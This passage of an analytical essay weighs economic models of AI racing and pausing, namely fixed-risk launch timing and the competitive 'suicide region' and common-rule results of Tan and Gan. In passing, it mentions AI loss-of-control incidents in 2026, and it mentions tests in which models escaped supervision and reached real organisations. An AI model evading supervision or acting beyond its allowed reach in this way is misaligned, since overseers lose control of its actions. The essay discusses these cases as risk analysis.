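Some steps may carry the same risk whenever people take them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. They compare this assumption with a model by Jones in which each new idea is like a turn at Russian roulette. If five steps each carry a 2% risk, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.6% whether people take the steps in five years or in fifty. Only giving up some of the steps lowers it. Stopping after two would cut the risk to about 4% but forgo the gains from the other three.

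With a fixed risk, the best choice in Jones's model is to launch immediately or never. If the risk is below the cutoff, launching is worthwhile today, and each year of delay postpones the gains without making the launch safer. If the risk is above the cutoff, waiting does not help, because the risk will be just as high next year and people will be richer and more cautious. A delay between launch and gains lowers the cutoff, so some launches are no longer worthwhile, but it never makes a temporary pause the best choice. With γ = 2, a 2% risk is worth taking even if the gains are 20 years away, while a 3% risk is worth taking only if they come sooner.

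If a launch carries a 2% risk of catastrophe whenever it happens, the delay before its gains arrive is no reason to wait five years. This is a good reply to people who propose a pause without saying how the time would be used, unless firms still have so many older capabilities to adopt that a pause would not delay the gains.

The assumption of a fixed risk fits dangers that people can discover only by running the system, such as a property that no test on a weaker model would reveal. It fits less well when the failure is one of supervision, as in METR's exercise at Anthropic and the tests where models reached real organisations. Engineers can correct faults like those, so some work before a launch probably lowers the risk. But neither case shows that work would lower the risk that matters most here, which comes from a system much more capable than its supervisors.

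Moving faster can be the better choice even if safety research would make some progress during a pause, because a little progress is not enough to justify a year's wait, especially if the AI would also save lives. A person who expects slow progress in safety and large medical gains can reasonably oppose a pause without believing that safety research is useless.

### If rivals will build it anyway

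So far we have assumed that one planner chooses the speed for everyone. If a company slows down on its own, a competitor may take the same risk a few months later, and the company will have lost its position without making anyone safer.

Tan (2026) gives the starkest version of this argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two players who could each deploy AGI first. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a prize V. With probability 1 − π, the AGI causes a catastrophe and each player loses D. If there is no catastrophe, the follower gets a share S of the prize. S is close to zero when the winner takes almost everything.

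The catastrophe hurts both players equally whoever causes it, so D cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Deploying first is better than following whenever V is above

I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

which does not contain D. Deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above

(I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)

and this threshold rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region". Inside it, both players race even though each of them expects to lose by it.

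Suppose leading costs 10, the prize is 30, the chance of success is 80% and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is −6, which is the expected prize of 24 minus the expected loss of 20 and the cost of 10. The follower's is −20. Each player would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If each player lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the leader would expect −186 and the follower −200, so they would still race.

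The problem gets worse when a player believes it is more careful than its rival. If a player in the original example thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and the rival's 70%, leading lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if there were no prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites public statements by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as examples of the reasoning.

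The model proves less than its name suggests, because its players compare only leading with following. It assumes that somebody will deploy now, and leaves out the possibility that both wait while the chance of a safe AGI improves. Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, while his players are already in it. Neither model shows whether the race of 2026 is past that point, which is a political question.

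Tan's remedies, such as making the deployer legally liable for the damage or sharing the prize, change what the players receive. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets 40% of the prize. If the catastrophe does 1,000 in damage, the follower has to get about 49%, so the larger the danger, the more equal the split has to be.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Up to a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has positive expected value for them. Above that number, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether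 that makes it safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

### How much can one laboratory achieve?

Tan's follower cannot reduce the danger at all by waiting. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) makes the less extreme assumption that each laboratory's frontier adds its own share of the hazard. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much compute to put into research on stronger models. Each discounts the future, competes for a commercial prize that favours early arrival, and loses everything if a catastrophe starts at any of the three.

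| Who sets the pace | Compute for stronger models | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three laboratories with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
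| A common rule without a limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the gap by how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule, the industry accepts the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%. A racing laboratory requires 8.3%, of which 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the harm to the other two laboratories, and 7.5 from the fear of losing the prize.

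The size of that last part follows from Gan's assumption that racing laboratories put half of their compute into research. He then chose the strength of the contest that makes them do so. At that strength, a laboratory a year ahead of two equally matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. The 18 months and the 75% again come from the AI Futures Project. If full-speed development carried a risk below about 12%, no contest of this kind would reproduce the assumed speed. The model therefore shows that competition *could* produce a large excess of speed, but not that it has done so.

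If one of the three laboratories adopted the slow pace of the common rule and the others did not react, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 61%, because the other two would still create two-thirds of the original hazard. Gan finds that they would slow down part of the way in response to so large a change. In this model, restraint by one company reduces the risk, but much less than a rule that binds all three.

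Whether Tan's or Gan's assumption is right matters to any company considering slowing down alone. If the danger comes from the first AGI that anyone launches, as Tan assumes, a company that steps aside changes only who launches it. If it comes from each company's daily work with its own models, as Gan assumes, every company that slows down removes some of the danger. The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 happened in separate laboratories during separate tests, which is closer to Gan's assumption.

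A laboratory's prize is revenue and market leadership, and it can get both from subscriptions long before the economy grows faster. OpenAI's revenue grew rapidly while most executives still saw no effect from AI on their firms' productivity. The delay in benefits therefore gives society a reason to move more slowly but gives a competing laboratory almost none. The race would weaken if the prize arrived only with the growth gains. In Tan's example, a prize of 30 that arrived 20 years late would be worth about 4 to a firm that discounts at 10% a year, less than the 12.5 needed to make leading better than following.

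Better safety rules would not remove the pressure either. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, each laboratory still gains as much as before from arriving early. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but they would also raise their spending on stronger models from 50% to 75%, which would offset part of the benefit.

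If laboratories published every research finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But in practice they publish late and leave things out, and the findings would also reach competitors abroad and anyone who wanted to misuse them.

The argument from rivals can justify one company's decision not to slow down alone, even if everyone would be better off with a slower race. It is a weaker reason for a government to reject a common rule, because a government can bind every laboratory in its territory, though not those abroad. If foreign laboratories are a year behind, a government can delay its own by up to a year before they catch up, and in Gan's scenario the best use of that year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A longer delay would require an agreement with the other countries and a way to check that they kept to it.
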